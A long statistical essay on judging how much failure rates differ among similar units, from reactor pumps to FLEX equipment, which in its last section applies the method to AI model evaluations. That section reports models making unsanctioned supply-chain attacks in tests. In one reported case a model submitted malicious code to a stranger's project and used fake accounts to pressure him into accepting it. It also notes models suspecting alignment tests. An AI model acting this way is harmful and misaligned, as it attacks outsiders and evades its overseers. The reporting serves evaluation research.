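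The 20% figure assumes that 40% of the values lie outside a range that was supposed to miss 10%. This is close to the record of Cooke's space scientists, whose ranges missed 44%, and his dispersion specialists, whose ranges missed 37%. If the 1975 ranges had been one expert's guesses about single quantities, 20% would look about right. However, the ranges were mainly summaries of published rates, and the curve was meant to describe how plants differ. The calibration studies provide no evidence about those differences.

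Martz proposed to estimate the width from data instead. His empirical Bayes model uses the estimates themselves to work out the distribution they came from. It has two components of variation and produces a curve for the differences between experts that allows for bias in their estimates. Splitting the variation works like the statistician's correction on the pump panel. If several sources' estimates for a valve have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the log scale, and each estimate contains an error of about 0.7, the real differences have a standard deviation of √(1.0² − 0.7²), or 0.71, and R is about 16. Broadening the original 1.0 in the usual way gives a τ of 1.95 and an R of about 2,100. Martz's abstract reports a similar gap in a real case, where the broadened curve was more than two orders of magnitude broader than his model's. He concluded that the usual procedure was generally much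 more conservative than his.

The weak point is treating differences between experts as differences between plants. Martz states that the curve for differences between experts describes the population of plants only under certain conditions, for example if each expert reported the experience of a different plant. If the experts were all estimating the same thing, the differences between them would reflect only their disagreement, not variation among plants.

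Such disagreement can be large. In a European exercise from the 1980s, reported by Amendola, eight teams analysed the same emergency water system of one French reactor design, and their first estimates of its failure probability differed by a factor of 25. After the teams compared notes on how the system might fail, the factor rose to 36. When they used the same fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that would disable the system) but different failure data, it fell to 9. When they also used the same data, it fell almost to 1. Eight draws from a normal distribution span 2.85 standard deviations on average, so an analyst who mistook the factor of 9 for differences between units would calculate a τ of 0.77 and an R of about 20, even though the teams were all describing a single system, for which τ has no meaning.

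Apostolakis (1985) replied in the same journal with a three-page note, *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* Martz's *Response to "The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis"* (1985) appeared in the same issue. The quality of the experts matters for a range that someone estimated from memory. For the 1975 curves, the quality of the published rates matters more, as does whether those rates came from comparable machines. Better experts would not have fixed either problem, although they might have weighted the points more sensibly.

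In an earlier paper, *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) used a different way to account for doubts about experts. They estimated how often reactor cores melt, starting with a distribution based on operating experience, including near misses. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as one expert's opinion and used it to update their distribution, through a probability model of how credible that opinion was. The model allowed for the views of the study's critics. The analyst has to state how far she trusts the source, and a reader who disagrees can change that number. The 20% rule also includes a judgment about trust, but it applies the same judgment to every component and doesn't require analysts to justify it.

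### Uncertainty about a whole reactor

A parallel dispute, sometimes confused with this one, concerned the Reactor Safety Study's estimates for a whole reactor. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study in the late 1970s, claimed that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the study's core-melt probability with the operating record of US commercial reactors, then of reactors worldwide, and then of reactors worldwide and the US Navy's combined. It concluded that the study could have understated both the uncertainty and the median by a factor of 4 at most.

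A month later, Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) reconsidered these uncertainty factors in *WASH-1400: Quantifying the Uncertainties*. For accidents that caused early deaths, WASH-1400 had given a factor of 4 for the consequences and 5 for the probability. After allowing for things it had left out, Erdmann and colleagues thought that 15 and 20 would be better. Going from 5 to 20 multiplies the width on the log scale by 1.9, nearly the same as applying the 20% rule to a failure-rate curve.

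The similarity is a coincidence, or at least it doesn't support broadening the component curves. Erdmann and colleagues widened the range for a single quantity because they had found specific omissions. Similarly, a record of reactor operation can show that an average accident rate is implausible, but it includes too few accidents to show how much reactors differ from one another.

### Comparisons of judged spread with plant data

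The closest thing to a direct test of the second claim in Winkler and colleagues' review is a 1987 comparison by Mosleh and colleagues. They compared 12 distributions for component repair times, which experts had provided for reactor risk assessments, with repair times in the plants' own operating histories. They concluded that the experts consistently underestimated how much the average repair time varies from one plant or component to another.

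The same experts estimated the typical value fairly well. In 11 of the 12 cases, their mean was within a factor of four of the mean in the records, and in 9 cases it was too high, which Winkler and colleagues think may show some conservatism. Being badly informed in general therefore can't explain why the experts misjudged how much machines differ.

This evidence is limited because it concerns repair times, not failure rates. The review also doesn't report how much the experts understated the spread, so analysts can't derive a correction factor from it. Part of the apparent understatement may also be due to chance. Suppose that plants' true average repair times differ with a τ of 0.5, and that each plant's record contains ten repairs whose times have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. Chance then raises the observed spread to about 0.59, and an expert who correctly said 0.5 would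 appear to have understated the spread by 15%. Unless the comparison removed this effect, the experts understated the spread by somewhat less than it appeared.

A lack of help from elicitation specialists may also explain why the experts understated spread. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment* reviewed five case studies of reactor risk assessment for the NRC, one of them about component failure rates and maintenance data. It found that most applications relied on the experts' common sense, with little help from such specialists, though it also found evidence that expert opinions can work well in practice. Without that help, some experts who felt sure of the average failure rate may have described their uncertainty about it instead of the differences between plants, and so given a narrow distribution.

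The evidence gives some reason to suspect that experts' middle estimates of τ are too low, at least for people who know a few units well, but not enough to justify doubling those estimates. The case for widening an expert's range around her estimate of τ is much stronger. The calibration studies suggest widening it by a factor of about 2 on the log scale for experts with no practice or feedback.

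Better plant data have since become available for checking such judgments. Gentillon (1991), in *Component Failure Data Handbook*, combined failure rates from published risk assessments of individual plants and a few other sources. Each combined rate has an upper bound that reflects how much the rate varies across the industry, and the handbook plots the separate estimates wherever there are at least four. It leaves out the data from WASH-1400, so its spreads don't depend on the 1975 curves. An analyst could use the spreads for some of these components as seed questions for a panel, provided she avoids components with the fewest estimates. A standard deviation estimated from only four plants has an error of about 40%, and chance variation in each plant's failures adds to that.

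## Turning an elicited spread into a degree of pooling

Once a panel has agreed on a distribution for the between-unit spread τ, the analyst can use it to estimate one unit's failure rate. She turns the distribution into a prior for that rate, corrects it if the seed questions show that the panel understates spread, combines it with the unit's own failures, and checks the result.

### A prior that counts as past failures

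The gamma-Poisson model, which keeps the arithmetic simple, assumes that each unit fails at random at a constant rate and that the rates in a group follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/β. If a new unit then fails f times in t demands, the estimate of its rate is (α + f) / (β + t). The group distribution therefore has the same effect on the estimate as α earlier failures of the new unit in β demands. *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate is a weighted average of the group's mean and the unit's own observed rate, f/t. The weight on the group's mean, called the pooling weight, is β / (β + t).

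The spread determines α. A gamma distribution has the same relative standard deviation as a lognormal distribution with spread τ if

α = 1 / (exp(τ²) − 1),

and β is then α divided by the group's mean. If R is 5, then τ is 0.41 and α is 5.4. If R is 20, τ is 0.76 and α is 1.26. In a group with a mean rate of 2%, the first prior counts as 5.4 failures in 272 demands and the second as 1.3 failures in 63.

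The gamma distribution has a longer lower tail than the lognormal and a shorter upper one. Gentillon and colleagues warn that when α is well below 1, the gamma's 5th percentile can be too small by orders of magnitude, so an analyst shouldn't report that percentile as evidence that a unit is very reliable.

### Correcting the panel with seed groups

If experts understate spread, the analyst can measure by how much and undo it. She needs seed groups, whose spreads somebody has measured well.

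1. The panel gives a value of R for each seed group, in the same way as for the real question.
2. The analyst converts each answer to τ, and divides the measured τ (with the part due to chance removed) by the elicited one.
3. She takes the geometric mean of these ratios and calls it k.
4. She multiplies every value in the panel's distribution for τ by k.

Since ln R = 3.92 τ, multiplying τ by k raises R to the power k. If k is 1.86, an R of 5 becomes 20. Multiplying R itself by 1.86, an easy mistake, would give only 9.3.

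The correction is rough when there are few seed groups. Suppose the ratios for five groups are 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.7. Their geometric mean is 1.86, but the 95% confidence interval for k runs from about 1.2 to 2.8, so the corrected R could be anything from 7 to about 90. The ratios also vary between groups, so the corrected τ for a new group would often be wrong by a third even if k were exactly 1.86. The analyst should therefore give it a 95% range of at least a factor of 2 either side of its middle value. If the panel's range is narrower, she should widen it as well as shift it.

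Multiplying by k does not change the answer of a panel that is sure the units are identical, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. A value of k also does not carry over from one panel to another, because experts with different kinds of experience probably err in opposite directions.

This uses data to construct a prior, which Bayesian analysis forbids if the same data then update it. For a similar correction, which adjusts the mean rate and not the spread, Gentillon and colleagues recommend estimating the adjustment from components with many failures and applying it to components with very few, so that no data are counted twice.

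### A good pump in a bad group, and a bad pump in a good one

The following table shows how correcting R from 5 to 20 changes the estimate for a new pump with 200 demands on record.

| Group's mean rate | New pump's record | Estimate at R = 5 | Estimate at R = 20 | Pooling weight at R = 5 and R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 failures in 200 | 1.15% | 0.48% | 58% and 24% |
| 0.2% | 4 failures in 200 | 0.32% | 0.63% | 93% and 76% |

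In the first row, the pump has done much better than its group, but a spread that is too small hides this by pulling its estimate up towards 2%. In the second row, the pump has failed ten times as often as its group's average, and a spread that is too small hides this by pulling its estimate down. If the plant replaces any pump whose estimated rate exceeds 0.5%, it will replace the good pump and keep the bad one with R = 5, and do the opposite with R = 20.

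The pooling weights are higher in the second row because 200 demands are less informative when failures are rare. A typical pump in that group would fail 0.4 times on average in 200 demands, and a record that short provides little evidence compared with a prior equivalent to 2,700 demands.

Even at R = 20, the estimate for the bad pump is only 0.63%, less than a third of its observed rate of 2%. This is partly because the gamma distribution has a short upper tail. With a lognormal distribution of the same mean and spread, the estimates would be about 0.35% at R = 5 and 0.75% at R = 20. But the main reason is that a pump this bad is improbable under the model at either value of R. The chance that a pump from this group fails four or more times in 200 demands is about 1 in 600 at R = 5 and about 1 in 190 at R = 20. An analyst who sees such a small probability should ask whether the pump belongs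 in the group.

### Why one value of τ isn't enough

If the analyst uses the panel's whole distribution for the spread, the pump's record also changes her beliefs about the spread. A pump that fails far more often than its group is evidence that the pumps differ more than she thought, so she should borrow less from the group. Treating the middle of the distribution as the true spread instead fixes the pooling weight before the pump has been tried, and the weight stays the same however surprising the pump's record is.

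Suppose a panel thinks R is equally likely to be 5 or 20. The obvious single value is 10, halfway between them on the log scale.

| Group's mean rate | New pump's record | R fixed at 10 | R equally likely to be 5 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 failures in 200 | 0.76% | 0.64% |
| 0.2% | 4 failures in 200 | 0.45% | 0.55% |
| 0.2% | 10 failures in 200 | 0.88% | 1.35% |

In the last row, the record is nearly 400 times more probable at R = 20 than at R = 5, so the analysis gives the smaller value almost no weight. With R fixed at 10, the estimate cannot adapt in this way.

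The calculation for a full distribution is not much harder. The analyst draws several thousand values of τ from the panel's distribution and computes α, β and the estimate for each. She then averages the estimates, weighting each in proportion to the probability of the pump's record under that value of τ. If other pumps in the group have records, she includes them in the weights too.

Using the whole distribution also gives an interval that reflects uncertainty about the spread. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*, re-analysed four trials of ear acupuncture for cocaine dependence, with dropping out of treatment as the outcome. The conventional method estimated τ as zero and gave an odds ratio of 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.55. With a prior distribution for the spread, the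 odds ratio barely changed, at 1.13, but the interval widened to 0.71 to 1.94. The conventional interval was narrower only because it treated the estimate of τ from four trials as certain.

### How much the spread is worth knowing

Borrowing should make estimates more accurate, and it is possible to calculate by how much. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, measure it by the fall in total squared error, averaged over the distribution that generates the units' true values. Their formula applies to normal data when the group's mean and spread both have to be estimated from the units themselves. With d units, each measured with sampling variance v, borrowing removes a fraction

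(1 − 3/d) × v / (v + τ²)

of the error that would remain if each unit were estimated alone. If the analyst knew τ exactly, the first factor would be 1 − 1/d.

Suppose each pump has failed about four times, so v is about 0.25 on the log scale, and τ is 0.41. With 50 pumps, borrowing removes 56% of the error, and knowing τ would raise that only to 59%. With five pumps, borrowing removes 24%, and knowing τ would double that to 48%. Expert judgment about spread is therefore most valuable for small groups.

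A wrong τ can eliminate almost all of this gain. Suppose the five pumps have a τ of 0.76 (R = 20), but the analyst uses 0.41 (R = 5). Borrowing then removes less than 1% of the error, compared with 24% if she had used the right value. If she instead uses 0.76 when the true value is 0.41, she still removes 36% of the error, out of a possible 48%. These figures are averages over the group, and the estimate for an unusual pump is worse than average when τ is too small.

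This supports advice that statisticians often give without a calculation, which is to err towards overestimating spread. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* that underestimating spread is commonly considered more harmful, and they suggest leaning towards larger values when simplifying a prior.

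Ghosh and colleagues also compare learning the group's mean from the units with pulling every unit towards a value fixed in advance. For d units, learning the mean gives a lower error when the correlation between their true values exceeds about 1/(d − 1), or roughly 0.1 for ten units. Similar machines will usually be well above this threshold. The theorem also assumes that the fixed value is the correct long-run average, so the case for learning the mean is probably even stronger in practice.

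### Spreads measured in past data

An analyst may not need a panel if somebody has already measured the spread in many comparable groups. Turner and colleagues did this for medicine, using 14,886 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, containing 77,237 studies, from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Half of these meta-analyses had three studies or fewer, far too few to estimate τ individually, but they could estimate how τ is distributed by fitting a single model to all of them. This produced 80 priors, one for each combination of 16 types of outcome and five types of comparison.

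The priors differ a good deal by outcome. For trials of a drug against placebo, the median τ is 0.14 for death from any cause, which makes R about 1.7. For a biological marker such as a blood test, the median τ is 0.41 and R is about 5. Death leaves little room for judgment, but researchers can choose how to measure a marker and where to draw the line between normal and abnormal. For pumps, the equivalent contrast would be between a failure to start, which everyone records in the same way, and degraded performance, which each plant may define differently. A panel that judges the spread for one shouldn't reuse it for the other.

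Turner and colleagues also give a general prior for any medical setting. Its median R is about 3, like that of the distribution Ren and colleagues used as a fallback, but its 95% range extends from about 1.2 to about 400. So even with data from thousands of past groups, knowing only that a new group is medical leaves its spread very uncertain.

Their other worked example shows how strongly such a prior can influence the results. It uses four trials that compared ticlopidine plus aspirin with oral anticoagulants in patients with coronary stents, with major bleeding as the outcome.

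| Method | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Estimated τ² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate from the four trials | 0.37 (0.14 to 0.98) | 0.59 (0.005 to 30) |
| Prior for this type of outcome and comparison | 0.54 (0.23 to 0.92) | 0.04 (0.001 to 0.95) |
| General medical prior | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.94) | 0.16 (0.005 to 2.07) |
| Any τ from 0 to 5 equally likely | 0.36 (0.03 to 2.18) | 1.66 (0.02 to 18.7) |

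The specific prior moved the estimate of R from about 20 to about 2, and the odds ratio most of the way to the 0.61 that complete pooling gives. Turner and colleagues reasonably prefer this to a τ² that could be anything between 0.005 and 30. But the result came mostly from the prior, so if these four trials really did differ more than trials in most meta-analyses do, the analysis would have hidden it. They also suspect that their database understates spread, because it omits meta-analyses that review authors described only in the text, and those may be more varied.

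Few engineers have data on 14,886 past groups. Röver and colleagues used a more realistic number, 40 meta-analyses from reports by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. They fitted a half-normal distribution (the upper half of a normal curve centred on zero) to the spreads and used it to predict τ for the next report. They then repeated this with fewer past analyses. The table compares their results with a default prior, explained below, that uses no past data.

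| Past analyses used | Median τ | 95th percentile of τ | R at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 20 most recent | 0.18 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 10 most recent | 0.32 | 1.32 | 180 |
| 5 most recent | 0.38 | 2.14 | 4,400 |
| None (default prior) | 0.34 | 0.98 | 47 |

With ten past groups or fewer, the data could not rule out very large spreads, and the resulting prior was vaguer than the default. An analyst with five seed groups has the same problem. She can use them to check roughly whether her panel tends to understate spread, but they can't replace the panel. The numbers would be different for pumps with long records, because IQWiG's 40 analyses had only about three studies each.

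Röver and colleagues also warn against treating past estimates of τ as a sample of true spreads, because estimates from small groups are often exactly zero and sometimes far too large. The model has to use each group's original data to separate real differences in spread from errors in the estimates.

Even when a panel judges the spread, the analyst can compare its distribution for τ with past data. If the whole distribution lies below the spreads found in similar groups, the experts should be able to explain why their units are so much more alike.

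### Weakly informative priors

An analyst with neither a panel nor past data can still rule out absurd spreads. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, discuss how to do this with only two to five studies. A flat prior on τ fails with two studies because the resulting probabilities do not add up to a finite total. It works with three or more, but is usually too cautious.

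They advise against the inverse-gamma distribution, another traditional choice. It is convenient for estimating the variance of directly observed measurements, where two unequal values prove that the variance isn't zero. Unequal records from two pumps don't prove that τ is above zero, since chance can explain the difference. Inverse-gamma priors meant to be neutral also tend to put too much probability on very large spreads, and small changes to their settings can change the results.

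The default in the table above is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5, which statisticians commonly regard as conservative for odds ratios. It puts a 5% probability on an R above 47. Raw failure rates can vary more than odds ratios do, so the analyst should choose her own scale. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that R exceeds some value, the scale is that value's natural logarithm divided by 7.68. A value of 100 gives a scale of 0.6.

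The half-normal family also makes it easy to test how much the prior matters. A prior that favors larger spreads than another throughout its range will generally lead to a posterior that does too. The analyst can try scales of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 and see whether her decision about the pump changes. If it does, the decision depends on the spread, and a panel is worth the expense.

### Mixtures that let go of the group

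A full distribution for τ loosens pooling when a unit's record differs from its group's, but only as far as the panel's range allows. If the panel was sure that R is near 5, a very bad pump's estimated failure rate will still be reassuringly low. A robust mixture protects against this by giving the panel's prior a probability of, say, 80% and the other 20% to a much vaguer prior, which would apply if the panel were wrong about the group or the pump's place in it. The pump's record then shifts the probability between the two priors.

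In the table, the panel's prior has an R of 5 and a mean of 0.2%. The vague prior has the same mean and an α of 0.5, which corresponds to an R of about 60.

| New pump's record | Panel's prior alone | Mixture | Vague prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 200 | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| 4 failures in 200 | 0.32% | 0.72% | 1.00% |
| 10 failures in 200 | 0.53% | 2.33% | 2.33% |

The panel's prior predicts roughly one failure, so the mixture stays close to that prior after one failure. Four failures raise the probability of the vague prior from 20% to 59%, and ten raise it to almost 100%.

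The vague prior shouldn't be too vague. If it spreads its probability over an enormous range, it assigns little probability to any particular record, so the panel's prior can outweigh it even when the panel's prior fits badly. The mixture would then appear to protect against a badly fitting panel prior but wouldn't.

Mixtures belong to a large family of methods for borrowing data. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of using trials in one group of patients, such as adults, to learn about another, such as children. It covers 218 methods from 159 papers. Of the 184 Bayesian methods, 164 adjust the amount of borrowing according to how well the two sets of data agree, and 20 fix it in advance. The power prior, one of the best-known methods, raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power between 0 (ignore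 the data) and 1 (count them in full). That power can be estimated from the data.

Wang and colleagues point out that unusual data from the target group can distort adaptive borrowing. The method uses the same record to estimate a pump's failure rate and to set how much the group counts, so a pump with an unlucky record loses some of the group's steadying influence just when it needs it. Borrowing a fixed amount avoids this problem but fails badly when the group is a poor guide. For safety, the error from adaptive borrowing is usually less harmful, because it leads a plant to inspect a good pump rather than trust a bad one.

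### Priors for portable reactor equipment

US nuclear plants keep portable pumps, generators and compressors, known as FLEX equipment, for extreme events that could overwhelm their installed systems. This equipment seldom runs except in tests, so there is little data on how often it fails. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body, borrowed from the long records of similar installed equipment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Idaho National Laboratory to review its method. The review by Gentillon and colleagues describes a case in which nearly every step went wrong in an instructive way.

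The owners' group divided the equipment into 16 classes, each of which could fail to start or fail while running. For a class with fewer than 50 demands or 100 running hours, it took the distribution for similar installed equipment and multiplied its mean and standard deviation by 4. It then increased the variance by a second factor, which it chose by trial and error so that, after the update with the portable equipment's own data, the square root of the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile fell between 5 and 10 if possible.

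The reviewers objected first that nobody had validated the factor of 4, and proposed checking it on classes with plenty of data. Their summary of the data allows a rough check, because nine combinations of class and failure type have at least six failures. Dividing each observed rate by the rate for installed equipment gives ratios from 0.7, for medium-voltage turbine generators failing to start, to 17, for high-pressure diesel pumps failing to start. The geometric mean is about 4.8, so 4 was a fair guess at the middle. But even after removing the part due to chance, the ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the log scale, equivalent to an R of about 40.

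This variation matters because multiplying a prior's mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change its relative spread. The factor of 4 moved each prior upwards without allowing for the possibility that the right factor was 1 or 16. Only the second factor could allow for that, and the owners' group did not base it on how much the ratios vary.

The reviewers objected most seriously to how the owners' group chose that second factor. A prior has to come before the data, but the analysts adjusted this one until they liked the posterior. This also defeats the purpose of collecting data, because the posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and the procedure kept widening it again. Gentillon and colleagues write that one correct response to a posterior analysts dislike is to obtain more data, and that it is incorrect to go back and change the prior.

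The same rule applies when a new pump's record looks improbable under the panel's prior. The analyst can't raise τ until the estimate seems sensible. But before she sees the record, she can choose a mixture prior, which determines how the influence of the panel's prior will shrink if the record conflicts with it.

The reviewers also thought the target of 5 to 10 was probably too small. The analysts had started from a central value and widened the range until it looked reasonable, and Tversky and Kahneman found that almost exactly this process produces ranges that are too narrow. An arithmetical error also affected all four priors for failure to start. Correcting it changed the variance factors for those classes from 30, 30, 350 and 35 to 1, 1, 35 and 3. Some of the data were especially sparse, with one class of pump consisting of two machines at a single site and another having no records.

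Gentillon and colleagues concluded that the priors were inadequate for risk assessments at that time. They suggested a "constrained noninformative" prior as an acceptable alternative. It fixes the mean at some multiple of the installed equipment's rate and sets α at about 0.5, like the vague prior in the mixture example. One advantage is that two analysts who agree on the mean will get the same prior. But this prior assumes a very wide spread for every class, including any that experts know to be nearly uniform, so it loses much of the information in the installed equipment's long record.

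### When a wider spread looks like good news

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove a result that seems to contradict much of the above. They consider a system that must never fail during its working life, such as the software in a reactor's protection system. For a given mean failure rate, the system is more likely to survive without a failure if the possible rates are spread more widely around that mean, in a sense they define exactly.

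Variation among units raises the chance of a long run without failure because only the first failure matters. A very bad unit can end a run only once, however high its rate, while a very good unit may never fail. Suppose a group of pumps has a mean failure rate of 2%, and a plant needs one pump to work 200 times in a row. If all the pumps have a rate of exactly 2%, the chance is 1.8%. It rises to 5% at R = 5 and 17% at R = 20. In Strigini and Wright's most extreme example, a system with a mean failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, because there is a 99% chance that it never fails and a 1% chance that it always does. A system known to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 90% chance of surviving as many demands.

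If an expert's mean is trustworthy, an overconfident distribution around it is the safer mistake, because it gives a pessimistic prediction of survival. A regulator who insists on wider ranges to be cautious will get a more optimistic prediction.

This is correct for a unit with no record of its own, but it does not justify understating the spread when pooling. The theorem assumes a fixed mean, but once a unit has a record, the mean depends on the spread. The table gives the chance that a pump survives its next 200 demands.

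| Group's mean rate | What the analyst knows about the pump | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing yet | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 0 failures in 200 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.2% | Nothing yet | 68% | 71% |
| 0.2% | 4 failures in 200 | 54% | 32% |

Before the pump has a record, the wider spread always gives the better chance, by the theorem. In this example it still does after 200 demands without failure, although Strigini and Wright point out that this isn't true of every pair of priors. After four failures, when optimism is most dangerous, the smaller spread gives the more optimistic prediction, because under that prior the failures look like bad luck.

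The result also depends on stopping at the first failure. If a plant repairs its pumps and carries on, the expected number of failures is the number of demands times the mean rate, whatever the spread. With backup pumps, a wider spread can increase the risk. Suppose a safety system has two identical pumps that share one unknown failure rate, with a mean of 2%, and fails only if neither pump starts. Its chance of failing on a given demand is the mean of the squared rate, which grows with the spread. It is 4.0 in 10,000 if the rate is exactly 2%, 4.7 at R = 5 and 7.2 at R = 20. Strigini and Wright show that their pessimistic bound can fail for such parallel systems unless the systems are very unreliable. An analyst who understates the spread for a pair of backup pumps understates the risk, as long as the pumps have no operating record. Once they have met 200 demands between them without a failure,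 the wider spread gives the lower chance, 1.6 in 10,000 at R = 5 and 0.4 in 10,000 at R = 20.

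## How much failure rates differ among related AI models

A new AI model, like a new pump at a plant, has almost no record of its own, but testers know how often its predecessors misbehaved. The between-unit spread τ determines how useful those older records are for estimating the new model's failure rate. Here a unit is one model, and its failure rate is the share of test runs in which it does something its instructions prohibit.

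An AI model's failure rate is easy to measure because a tester can run the same test on it 500 times, whereas a plant can't start a new pump 500 times for this purpose. But there are few related models to test, and a developer releases the models in a line one after another, each usually more capable than the last, so it is hard to measure how much their failure rates vary.

### Two models

Most of the usable measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested how well seven models could hack, using 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. Some of the models acted against real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it.

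*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI built to measure how often models make such attacks. Each of its 100 scenarios gives the model a hacking puzzle, a list of the addresses it may attack, and usually notes showing that all earlier attempts have failed. The model appears to have open internet access, but another AI model simulates the whole environment, so no real system is at risk. A run counts as a failure here if the model tries to deliver malicious code to an outside software project as a way into the target network.

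OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release, ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, for about 500 runs per model, with fewer for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is exactly 146 in 500, but no whole number of attacks in 500 gives 6.3%, so Sol's total number of runs was probably slightly different, though not by enough to matter.

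The odds of an attack were 0.41 for Astra and 0.067 for Sol, so their log-odds differ by 1.81. Dividing by √2, as for any pair of units picked at random, gives an estimate for τ of 1.28. But one difference may be small or large by luck. Whatever τ is, the squared difference divided by 2τ² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and falls between 0.00098 and 5.02 for 95% of pairs. The 95% interval is therefore

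0.57 < τ < 41.

The interval for the range ratio R runs from about 9 to a number with 70 digits. The interval is wide because there are too few models, so running each model a million times would not narrow it.

### Eight models

A later AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), covers more models. It gives results on the same 100 scenarios for three OpenAI models and five from Anthropic. The table lists each developer's models roughly in order of release. "Fabricated" refers to runs in which the model's written reasoning described the results of its own commands as fake.

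| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | When it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | "Fabricated" in 24% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | "Fabricated" in 89% of runs |
| *Anthropic* | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of working memory in 153 runs |
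| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Reasoning often raised the possibility of an alignment test |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | The same |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | The same |

Astra and Sol scored about the same as in the first report, so the test gives stable results when AISI runs it the same way. But an estimate of τ from two models depends heavily on which two the analyst has. She would estimate 0.10 from Opus 4.8 and Sol, and 4.3 from Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

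Two of the eight models never attacked, so their observed odds are zero and have no logarithm. A common remedy is to add half a failure and half a success to every count. The log-odds then have a standard deviation of 2.6, and subtracting the part due to chance leaves a τ of about 2.5. A better method is to treat each count as binomial and find the τ that makes all eight counts most probable. This gives a τ of about 3, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.7 to 7.

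These values are far larger than the pump panel's middle estimate of 0.54. That estimate implies an R of about 8, while even a τ of 1.7 implies an R of about 800. An analyst who combined these eight models with that much spread would borrow almost no information from one model to estimate another's failure rate.

Knowing a model's developer doesn't help predict its failure rate on this test. With the half-failure adjustment, the average log-odds are −3.6 for Anthropic's models and −3.4 for OpenAI's, while the standard deviation within each company's models is about 3. Two developers are too few to show that developers are alike in general, but the data give no reason to think that a model is more like others from its own company than like a competitor's.

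The interval for τ would narrow slowly as the number of models grew. Even with 30 models and enough runs on each, its upper limit would be about a third above the estimate. No developer has 30 comparable models, so an analyst who needs the spread within one line of models will have to rely partly on judgment.

### Chance and repeated scenarios

Short tests exaggerate the differences between models, just as short records do for pumps. In the exercise that went wrong, seven models shared 122 runs, about 17 each. A model with no failures in 17 runs could easily have a true failure rate of 10%, and the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 16%.

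Five hundred runs largely remove this problem, but the runs are not independent, because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios five times each. Some scenarios provoke attacks much more often than others. Souly and colleagues set aside the ten that had most often provoked Astra in early testing. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on those ten, compared with about 27% of runs on the other 90. In the extreme case, all five runs of a scenario would always end the same way, and 500 runs would provide no more evidence than 100. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would then show only that its attack rate is probably below 3%, instead of below 0.6%.

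Repetition barely affects the comparison of Astra with Sol. Even in the extreme case, the 95% interval for the difference in their log-odds would run from about 0.9 to 2.7, so the two models almost certainly differ on this test. Repetition matters more for the models with failure rates near zero, whose log-odds are the least certain and the furthest from the average.

A hierarchical model (one that estimates several levels of variation at once) handles this by splitting up the log-odds of failure for each model in each scenario:

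log-odds = overall average + model + scenario + this model in this scenario.

The spread τ is the standard deviation of the second term. The third term describes how strongly a scenario induces failures in every model, and the fourth describes scenarios that induce failures in one model in particular. Because AISI gave all the models the same scenarios, the third term cancels when the analyst compares models. The fourth doesn't cancel, but it averages out over 100 scenarios. If AISI had reported only the ten scenarios that were worst for Astra, the fourth term would not have averaged out, and it would have exaggerated the gap between Astra and every other model.

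In 2025, AISI released HiBayES, a software framework for this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to a different question, whether an evaluation can stop early without changing its conclusions. For each test condition, it compares the results of all 2,000 trials with the results up to the point where a stopping rule would have ended testing. It then pools the differences across conditions with a random-effects model, so that estimates for conditions with unclear results draw on data from the others. The same structure would estimate τ if the units were models instead of test conditions. An analyst interested in spread would gain most by using the trials saved by early stopping to test additional models.

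### Changing the test

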